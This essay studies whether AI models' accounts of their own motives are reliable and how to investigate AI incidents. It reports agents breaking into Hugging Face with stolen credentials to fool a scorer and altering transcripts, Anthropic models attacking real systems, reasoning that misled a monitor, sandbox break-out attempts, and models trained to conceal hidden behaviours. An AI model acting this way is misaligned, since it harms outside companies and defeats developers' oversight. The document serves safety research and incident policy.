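An honest agent can report its motive accurately only if it knows why it acted. Anyone can read the agent's log, but a model that rereads its own log also repeats many of the internal calculations it made when it acted, so it may have access to traces of the cause that a different model lacks. Researchers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which a person can usually notice without observing her own behaviour.

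Several experiments suggest that models have some privileged access to their own behaviour and internal workings. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after training, models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself can produce explanations that follow later changes in its behaviour, even though the explanations it was trained on stayed the same.

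In an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, models came closer to reporting a reason. They were trained to give randomly chosen weights to different features when sorting items into categories, and they then reported those weights accurately. A coding agent with this ability might report that it gives delay twice as much weight as being unwatched, which would help predict what it does next. But the report would not show which consideration decided a particular case because, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the model may be drawing on stored knowledge of its tendencies.

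In other experiments, models had no advantage in describing themselves. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The researchers also studied temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. After writing a sentence, models can sometimes tell whether their temperature is high or low. This may not be introspection, because a different model that sees the same prompt and sentence does equally well, and a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature.

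If a model has no better access to its motives than an observer does, its explanation could still be right, but it would add nothing to what the observer could infer. Suppose an investigator reads the log and concludes that the agent wanted to finish quickly, and the agent then gives the same motive. If the agent got its answer by interpreting the same log, she would be counting the same evidence twice by treating that answer as further support. To check whether the agent's explanation adds anything, she can ask several other models why it acted. Its explanation has extra value only if it predicts the results of later experiments better than theirs do.

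### Changing a model's internal state and asking about it

Researchers have tested models' self-reports against a known answer by inserting a chosen state and asking the model whether it detects a change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing a known concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. The models sometimes detected the change and correctly named the concept, but only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, according to VentureBeat. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

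Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model responded in the assistant character its developer had trained it to adopt, which suggests the ability comes mainly from that later stage of training. Because there were no false alarms, a detection is useful when it occurs, even though the model misses many cases.

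It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A coding agent with the same limitation might report that something had affected its decision but make up what it was.

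Singh and colleagues added a control to the original design. In some trials they pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open models frequently reported in these trials too that someone had altered their activations, even after being instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models seem to have detected something odd without being able to tell whether the cause was in their activations or in the prompt.

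They also re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' activations. One such test presented a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and used the activations to measure how strongly the model favored the true answer. Gemma 3-27B correctly predicted which of three levels the measurement would fall into 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. Success on this test therefore doesn't require introspection.

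Even an accurate report of an internal state may not come from introspection in a strong sense. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. The rule could be reliable without monitoring anything as its own state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism.

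A model's statement about its motive might be useful even if the model doesn't understand that motive, just as a smoke alarm is useful without understanding fire. But people know what sets off a smoke alarm, including burnt toast. Nobody knows what leads a model to say that it wanted to avoid oversight, so an investigator cannot assume that a statement that was reliable in one experiment will be reliable in a real incident.

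### Self-ratings and measured behaviour

A statement such as "I am harmless" describes a tendency, so researchers can compare it with what the model does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. They trained each model on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model broadly harmful. They then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. Counting the three originals, this gave them 15 models to compare on three measures:

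- **Harmful output** was the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts, as scored by GPT-4.1.
- **Stated intent** was how often the model chose the harmful option in hypothetical scenarios.
- **Self-rating** was how harmful the model said it was, averaged over four ways of asking. One way was to have it answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

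The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored 0.07 for harmful output and stated no harmful intent.

| Most recent training | Harmful output | Stated intent | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Vaugrante and colleagues ranked the 15 models on each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean two rankings were identical. The correlation was 0.90 between harmful output and stated intent, 0.89 between stated intent and self-rating, and 0.79 between harmful output and self-rating. The researchers conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking the model.

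The correlations are high partly because the models include undamaged and badly damaged ones, which are easy to tell apart. A developer is more likely to need help judging a model she has tried to repair, and the self-reports were less accurate for such models. After the second round of training, the trivia models' harmful output was still about six times that of the originals, but their stated intent and self-ratings had mostly recovered. This mismatch was mostly in the two smaller models, as the full-size model's harmful output fell to 0.18. The smallest model trained on code was slightly more harmful after the repair than before it. A developer relying on the smaller models' accounts would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

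Stated intent is also limited evidence of a model's actual intent, because it consists of answers to a questionnaire. If training makes a model write like a villain, the model will presumably also claim a villain's aims and call itself harmful, without examining itself. All three measures would then rise together, and none would explain why the model gave a particular harmful answer. The models also had no incentive to hide anything, unlike an agent that expects its developer to retrain it if it confesses.

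### Training models to conceal

AuditBench shows that training can separate what a model does from what it says about itself. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted hidden behaviours in models, but the models often readily confessed when asked. This made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its motives, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, had another language model rewrite these to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. In some models they also penalised the original confessions, which worked better.

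All 56 models still showed their hidden behaviours more strongly than a model without the implanted behaviour. Training had changed the models' accounts of their behaviour but left the behaviour in place. A developer who penalises a model for admitting to bad behaviour risks accidentally training it to stop admitting to the behaviour while continuing it.

The researchers then had an investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the agent had a tool that got the model to continue many different pieces of plain text, outside its role as an assistant. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 22.2% for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been penalised in training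 for confessing it.

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked for Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. Using this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The text the model wrote outside its usual role suggested a hypothesis the investigator could test, so the investigator did not need the model to admit the favouritism.

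The researchers tried to make the models more honest by altering their activations in a direction associated with honest answers, but the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

### Training models to confess

Li and colleagues tried to make confessions more reliable by training GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and the user asked whether the answer was true. Half of the answers were wrong, but the model always told the truth when asked. None of the conversations mentioned hidden objectives.

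The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in its instructions. For example, one task told it to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and to keep the sharing confidential. Without the new training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. With the training, it nearly always admitted to having one, and it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where it had none.

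The admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, a measure that combines the share of hidden objectives they reveal with the share of admissions that are true. If half the models had a hidden objective and 1% of the others falsely admitted to one, this score would correspond to catching about 97% of the hidden objectives. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip made no difference to the share of details recovered.

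The wording of the question also mattered. Asking about a hidden objective worked best, and asking whether the responses were harmful worked worst. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training has made models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

This result is encouraging about honesty, but it is little evidence that models know their own motives. The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had read. It confessed to what the instructions told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. A coding agent that learned to avoid oversight during training would have no such instructions to read, and might sincerely deny the motive. The training also left the model just as able to complete its secret objective, so it helps people detect harm but does not prevent it.

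### What a confession is worth

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that the coding agent had a malign motive, and then asks the agent why it deleted the monitor. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to reflect that a malign agent has good reason to give an innocent excuse.

| The agent's account | If the motive was malign | If it was benign | Chance of a malign motive after hearing it |
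|---|---|---|---|
| Blames confusion | 80% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Confesses to avoiding oversight | 10% | 1% | 34% |
| Says something else | 10% | 9% | 5.5% |

The last column can be worked out from an example of 2,000 incidents, of which 100 are malign and 1,900 benign. The agent blames confusion in 80 of the malign incidents and 1,710 of the benign ones, so 80 of the 1,790 agents that blame confusion, or 4.5%, are malign. Confessions come from 10 malign agents and 19 benign ones, so 10 of the 29 agents that confess, or 34%, are malign.

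The excuse hardly changes the investigator's opinion because agents of both kinds usually give it. The confession makes a malign motive almost seven times as likely as before, since malign agents are ten times as likely to confess as benign ones. The confession is still more likely false than true, because benign agents are so much more common. It is therefore a reason to investigate further but not enough for a verdict.

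Repeating the question may add little evidence, because a benign agent that has confessed once, perhaps in response to a leading question, may well confess again.

Training can remove this asymmetry between excuses and confessions in two ways. If it teaches malign agents not to confess, as in AuditBench, their confession rate could fall from 10% to 1%. Both kinds of agent would then confess equally often, so a confession would leave the investigator's estimate at 5%. The same happens if training makes benign agents ten times as likely to confess, which a developer could cause unintentionally by rewarding models for sounding candid.

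Confession training could instead make the asymmetry much stronger. If 97% of malign agents confessed and 1% of benign ones did, a confession would raise the chance of a malign motive from 5% to 84%, and a denial would lower it to about 0.16%, so a denial would be good evidence of innocence. But suppose the training works only for objectives written in the instructions, and agents that acquired a malign motive some other way still confess only 10% of the time. If the investigator suspects that kind of motive, a denial would leave the chance at 4.6%, nearly 30 times what she would estimate if she assumed the training worked. Before trusting a denial, she needs to know that the training works for the kind of motive she suspects.

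### When a self-report deserves weight

An investigator should begin with how the developer trained the model. If training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, reasoning that shows no bad motive may only be a result of that training. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' reasoning text at least twice. The incidents affected three models, and Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the one involving Claude Mythos Preview changed that model's reasoning. Disclosing such incidents helps outsiders judge how far to trust the models' accounts of their motives.

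A model's account of its motive is also stronger evidence if someone has measured how often such accounts are true in similar models with planted motives. Without such measurements, an investigator can still give more weight to an admission that the model's training would have discouraged than to an excuse that it would have encouraged.

An agent's account is strongest when it includes a detail that the investigator can check and could not have guessed. If the agent says that it deleted the monitor to work unwatched and had already turned off a second log, she can look for the second log. Finding it turned off would confirm that act but not the motive, because the agent might have turned it off for speed. She can also test a claimed motive without deciding whether the agent was sincere. If the agent says it deleted the monitor for speed, she can see whether it leaves alone a monitor that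 doesn't slow it down.

Delaney and colleagues list evidence about a model's motives that companies should consider reporting, including honeypot experiments, cases where the model exploited flaws in how its training rewarded it, analysis of its activations, and records of misbehaviour in use. The list does not include the model's own account of its motives. That is sensible for a public report, whose readers may be unable to test what the model said. The account is more useful to an investigator who can rerun the incident, because even a false explanation can suggest an experiment she would not otherwise have tried.

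## Which test suits which decision

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them hacking exercises with other targets, and nobody had authorised them to access Hugging Face's systems. An objective test that covers unauthorised access needs no further facts, and Hugging Face could apply it without knowing whose agents they were. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

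### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Establishing the motive took much more work. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their exercises.

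Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible. The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the required method. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

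A language model labelled the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and judged this to be the main motive for about 60. It found that 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and judged this to be the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. Even so, early accounts of the attack, including The Decoder's, seem to have been mostly wrong in saying that the goal was to steal test solutions.

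The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged this, and found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

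On this evidence, the attack was a knowing violation. The agents also intended the break-in under the counterfactual definition, because it was a means to their goal. But there is little sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or escape human control. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks and only rarely about hiding from people. A subjective test could therefore class them as dangerous or not, depending on its definition of intent.

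The inquiry had serious limits. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. They could not replay the incident with controlled changes, which model forensics requires, and had to rely heavily on what the agents wrote. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were small tests, but more thorough ones would have been harder to notice.

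There was too much text for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though about 5% of the agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it deliberately misled them. None of these problems affects the objective verdict. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis recorded about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

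### Anthropic's inquiry into its own models

Anthropic had much better access when it investigated the break-ins by its own models. Its experiments led it to abandon an innocent explanation and conclude that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased.

Finding the incidents was a separate job from explaining them. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed these. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

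A filter can check hundreds of millions of transcripts for a web address, but nobody could investigate the motives behind them all. More than a month after disclosing the first three incidents, the company had only just settled on a new account of the motives in those cases and had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

### Stopping a system

A company should stop an agent that is breaking into someone's servers, whether the agent is hostile or confused, because the damage continues while people investigate its motive. Considering the agent's reasons can also delay or prevent the decision to stop it. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled an Anthropic monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included, but about 50% once researchers removed it.

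Ignoring the reasoning is also risky. The same monitor would probably have missed the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model if that model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Monitors should therefore use reasoning text to raise alarms but not to cancel them.

An objective rule for stopping also has to describe the forbidden act well. Claude Code has an automatic check that can block a dangerous action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which the check's instructions allow. A rule based on a list of permitted targets would not depend on how normal the session looked.

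Companies can also act before a system does harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements because it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. The decision depended on what the model might be able to do, so it did not require a harmful act or a motive.

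Motive matters more when a company decides whether to resume training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August once new requirements were in place. Isolation makes an attack harder whatever an agent's motive, but alignment training helps only if it changes what led the agents to attack. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

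### Choosing a repair

Knowing a model's motive is most useful to a developer who wants to change how the model behaves. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in similar circumstances, but the investigators found that different changes stopped different models.

| Model | What had little effect | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, which stopped the original plan |
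| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business: the model engaged with it in 67% of reruns, against 69% without the record | A notice that access was forbidden (23%), or a direct note from the operator (0%) |
| Internal research model | Seeing a real company's name: the model backed off in 5.5% of reruns | Permission to give up if the task had become impossible: it gave up in every rerun soon after its target failed |

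Opus 4.7 needed to be told clearly that it lacked permission, while the internal research model needed an accepted way to abandon an impossible task. A developer who treated both incidents as the same failure could easily have chosen a fix that worked for only one.

The fourth incident also suggests that models need a way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so failed because of a set-up error. During the session, it tried seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine, an attack that a working command might have prevented.

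In the Hugging Face case, hiding the solutions more securely would have made little difference, because the agents already had the answers. Removing the impossible exercises would have taken away much of their reason to attack, but it would not have changed their readiness to break into other people's systems for a better score, and that readiness might show up again in another task.

In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack, none of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 attacked it in 38% of runs after researchers had deliberately trained it in settings that encouraged it to exploit flaws in scoring. This suggests that such readiness can come from training that rewards cheating, and that developers can plausibly reduce the risk by removing those tasks. It doesn't show that such tasks caused the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

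Some repairs work even when the cause of the problem is unknown. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider set of alignment exercises, such as ones that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score for biased reasoning was 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version. The company still does not know the root cause. It had left early versions of these alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they might make the model lazy, and now regards that as a mistake.

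### Predicting behaviour elsewhere

Before releasing a model, a company needs to predict how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Companies mostly offer behavioural evidence. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But results from one setting may not carry over to another.

Anthropic ran eight models in two kinds of simulation. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The other was coding work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, and how often it tried to break out in the coding work.

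| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted break-out in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The correlation between the two rankings is zero. Eight models are too few to show that the behaviours are unrelated, and Anthropic warns that the exact order depends on details of the simulation. But Mythos 5.1 would have seemed the safest of the eight from the coding results alone, although it did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs.

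A motive could explain why a model behaves differently in two settings and predict what it would do in a third. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did severe harm only when they had described the environment as simulated. If that belief led to the harm, they should behave well on systems that are plainly real and badly on real systems that look simulated. An evaluator could test this prediction, but the existing results don't settle it, because the environment was in fact simulated.

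A mistaken account of a model's motive can make predictions worse. Anthropic's first account implied that its models would stop once they saw good evidence that their targets were real, but Mythos 5 often carried on. When deciding whether to release a model, the company should therefore use a claimed motive to choose the next behavioural test and base its decision on the result.

### Reporting an incident

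Reporting deadlines are too short for an inquiry into motive. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Delaney and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. METR expects a full investigation of motives and causes to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

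A duty to report only malign acts would also let companies excuse themselves. Anthropic's first explanation, which the company believed at the time, would have exempted its incidents. The duty should depend on what the system did, and the company can later add what it learns about the motive.

Once companies have reported incidents, information about motive helps to sort them. METR (2026) grades incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. These two scales can show whether models are becoming more willing to break rules and hide it. They are less useful for measuring damage, since an agent that wrecked a company's database by mistake would score low on both.

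### Assigning liability

Hugging Face's losses were the same whatever the agents wanted. In a negligence claim, a court would look mainly at whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Among the relevant facts, Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused a number of evaluations in early July while it dealt with a weakness that let agents gain unauthorised control of an internal system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The court could decide whether a careful developer would have restarted then, even if the court didn't know why the agents wanted to understand the scorer.

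Investigators who look into a model's motive can still uncover evidence about the company. If they trace an attack to training tasks that rewarded cheating, and the company knew about those tasks, the harm was easier to foresee. The claim would then depend on the company's state of mind, or on what it should have known, and the model's motive would matter only as evidence of that.

### What current rules require

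The table classifies the main rules by the test they use.

| Rule | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, harmful incidents | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk | Mostly objective |
| SB 53, deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Depends on the definition of deception |
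| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially the same text as SB 53 | As for SB 53 |
| EU code of practice | A model's capabilities and propensities, including lawlessness, misalignment with human intent and power-seeking | Mixed |
| Company safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities, opportunities for sabotage and the risk of misalignment | Mostly what a model could do |

SB 53 is not purely objective even about harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. These crimes generally require a guilty mind, so somebody would have to decide whether to attribute one to the model or judge only its acts.

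The Hugging Face attack shows how much the definition of deception could matter. Unless the attack injured someone or did catastrophic damage, it could count as a critical safety incident only under the category for deception. The agents altered records to fool their developer's scorer. This might be deception against the developer if the definition considers only function, but it is less clear if the definition requires intent, because the agents rarely reasoned about fooling people. The category also excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, though these tests were of hacking, not deception. A rule requiring companies to report unauthorised access to outsiders' systems would apply whether or not the agents were deceptive.

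The EU code covers lawlessness, which it treats as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests. This standard resembles negligence, and an evaluator can apply it to conduct. Power-seeking is harder to assess unless the evaluator first turns it into a list of acts, such as acquiring credentials that the task doesn't need.

Company frameworks rely less on motive. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and Google DeepMind's measures for internal uses where a model might undermine human control. Both base precautions on the damage a model could do in its position, which makes sense when nobody can establish the model's motives.

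Delaney and colleagues want companies to report evidence of a model's motive as well as its means and opportunity to do harm. But their guide covers only intentional or goal-directed risks and leaves out failures caused by a lack of ability. A company whose coding agent deleted its monitor would therefore need to know why the agent did it before deciding whether the deletion belonged in the report. It would be simpler to include the deletion and say that the motive was uncertain.

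### What an inquiry with known errors is worth

Suppose that 100 systems each do something harmful, and 5 of them have a malign motive. An inquiry correctly identifies 70% of the malign systems and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it flags 3.5 malign systems and 9.5 others, and misses 1.5 malign systems. The chance that a system is malign rises from 5% to 27% if it is flagged, and falls to 1.7% if it is cleared.

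A company that stopped only the accused systems would leave 87 harmful ones running. The inquiry could be more useful for deciding which systems need expensive retraining. Suppose retraining a system costs 1 unit and always removes a malign motive, while systems without such a motive need only a cheap fix. The table shows the total cost of three policies, excluding the inquiry itself.

| Cost of leaving one malign system as it is | Retrain none | Retrain the 13 accused | Retrain all 100 |
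|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 | 16 | 100 |
| 10 units | 50 | 28 | 100 |
| 200 units | 1,000 | 313 | 100 |

The inquiry helps only in the middle row. If a malign system would do little damage, even a 27% chance that a system is malign doesn't justify retraining it. If a malign system could do enormous damage, a 1.7% chance is too high, so the company should retrain every system whatever the result. With these error rates, the inquiry changes the best decision only if leaving a malign system alone is about 4 to 58 times as bad as retraining it.

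Nobody knows the real error rates, so companies should be especially careful about relying on an inquiry when a missed malign system could do catastrophic harm.

### An objective trigger, then an inquiry into motive

Stopping and reporting need a quick decision that doesn't depend on motive, while choosing a repair can benefit from a slower inquiry. It therefore makes sense to use the tests in sequence. METR has proposed something similar. As The Decoder describes it, companies would log all incidents of this kind and investigate the motives and causes of the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. A full procedure could go like this:

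1. If a system does something that meets a written description of harm, the company stops it and reports the incident, whatever reasons the system gives.
2. The company preserves the transcripts, the files and a working copy of the model.
3. Investigators study the motive, and the company uses their findings to choose lasting repairs and decide when to restart.
4. The company tests the repaired system's behaviour before relying on it.

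An innocent explanation may change the fix, but the incident stays on record. The sequence also limits the damage from mistakes about motive. If investigators wrongly blame confusion and the company only clarifies its instructions, the last step gives the company another chance to catch the behaviour.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows why the company has to preserve the model. OpenAI understandably encrypted the internal research model and restricted researchers' access to it after the attack, but this ruled out the experiments that could have tested the agents' stated reasons. An environment with no outside connections might have allowed those experiments without much risk. METR also wants investigators to be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally to retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour.

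One objection is that the procedure starts only after a system has done something harmful, so it can't catch a model that behaves well until the stakes are high. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it might be pretending to behave well. Companies can partly deal with this by also counting harmful acts in honeypots and by investigating a random sample of runs that look harmless, but a model that recognised every test could still get through. The procedure is a way to handle incidents, and a model's lack of incidents is weak evidence that it is safe to release.

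Companies that investigated only the worst incidents would miss a model that did only small harms, each with a good excuse. They should therefore also investigate a random sample of minor incidents and look for patterns across the rest.

The second stage may also not always be worth the effort. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and they still did not answer the main questions about training. Better isolation and broader alignment training may prevent many incidents even if nobody learns the motive. That is a good reason to skip the inquiry when an incident is minor and has an easy, general fix. It is a weaker reason when agents knowingly attack another company, because developers need to know whether the fix will still work when the next model faces a different task.

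The companies' incentives are harder to deal with. OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face inquiry covered and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. If a finding of bad motive brings heavier penalties, a company has a reason to keep the inquiry narrow or not to hold one. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to admit independent investigators after any serious harmful act, so that a company could not avoid an inquiry by saying its model had been confused.
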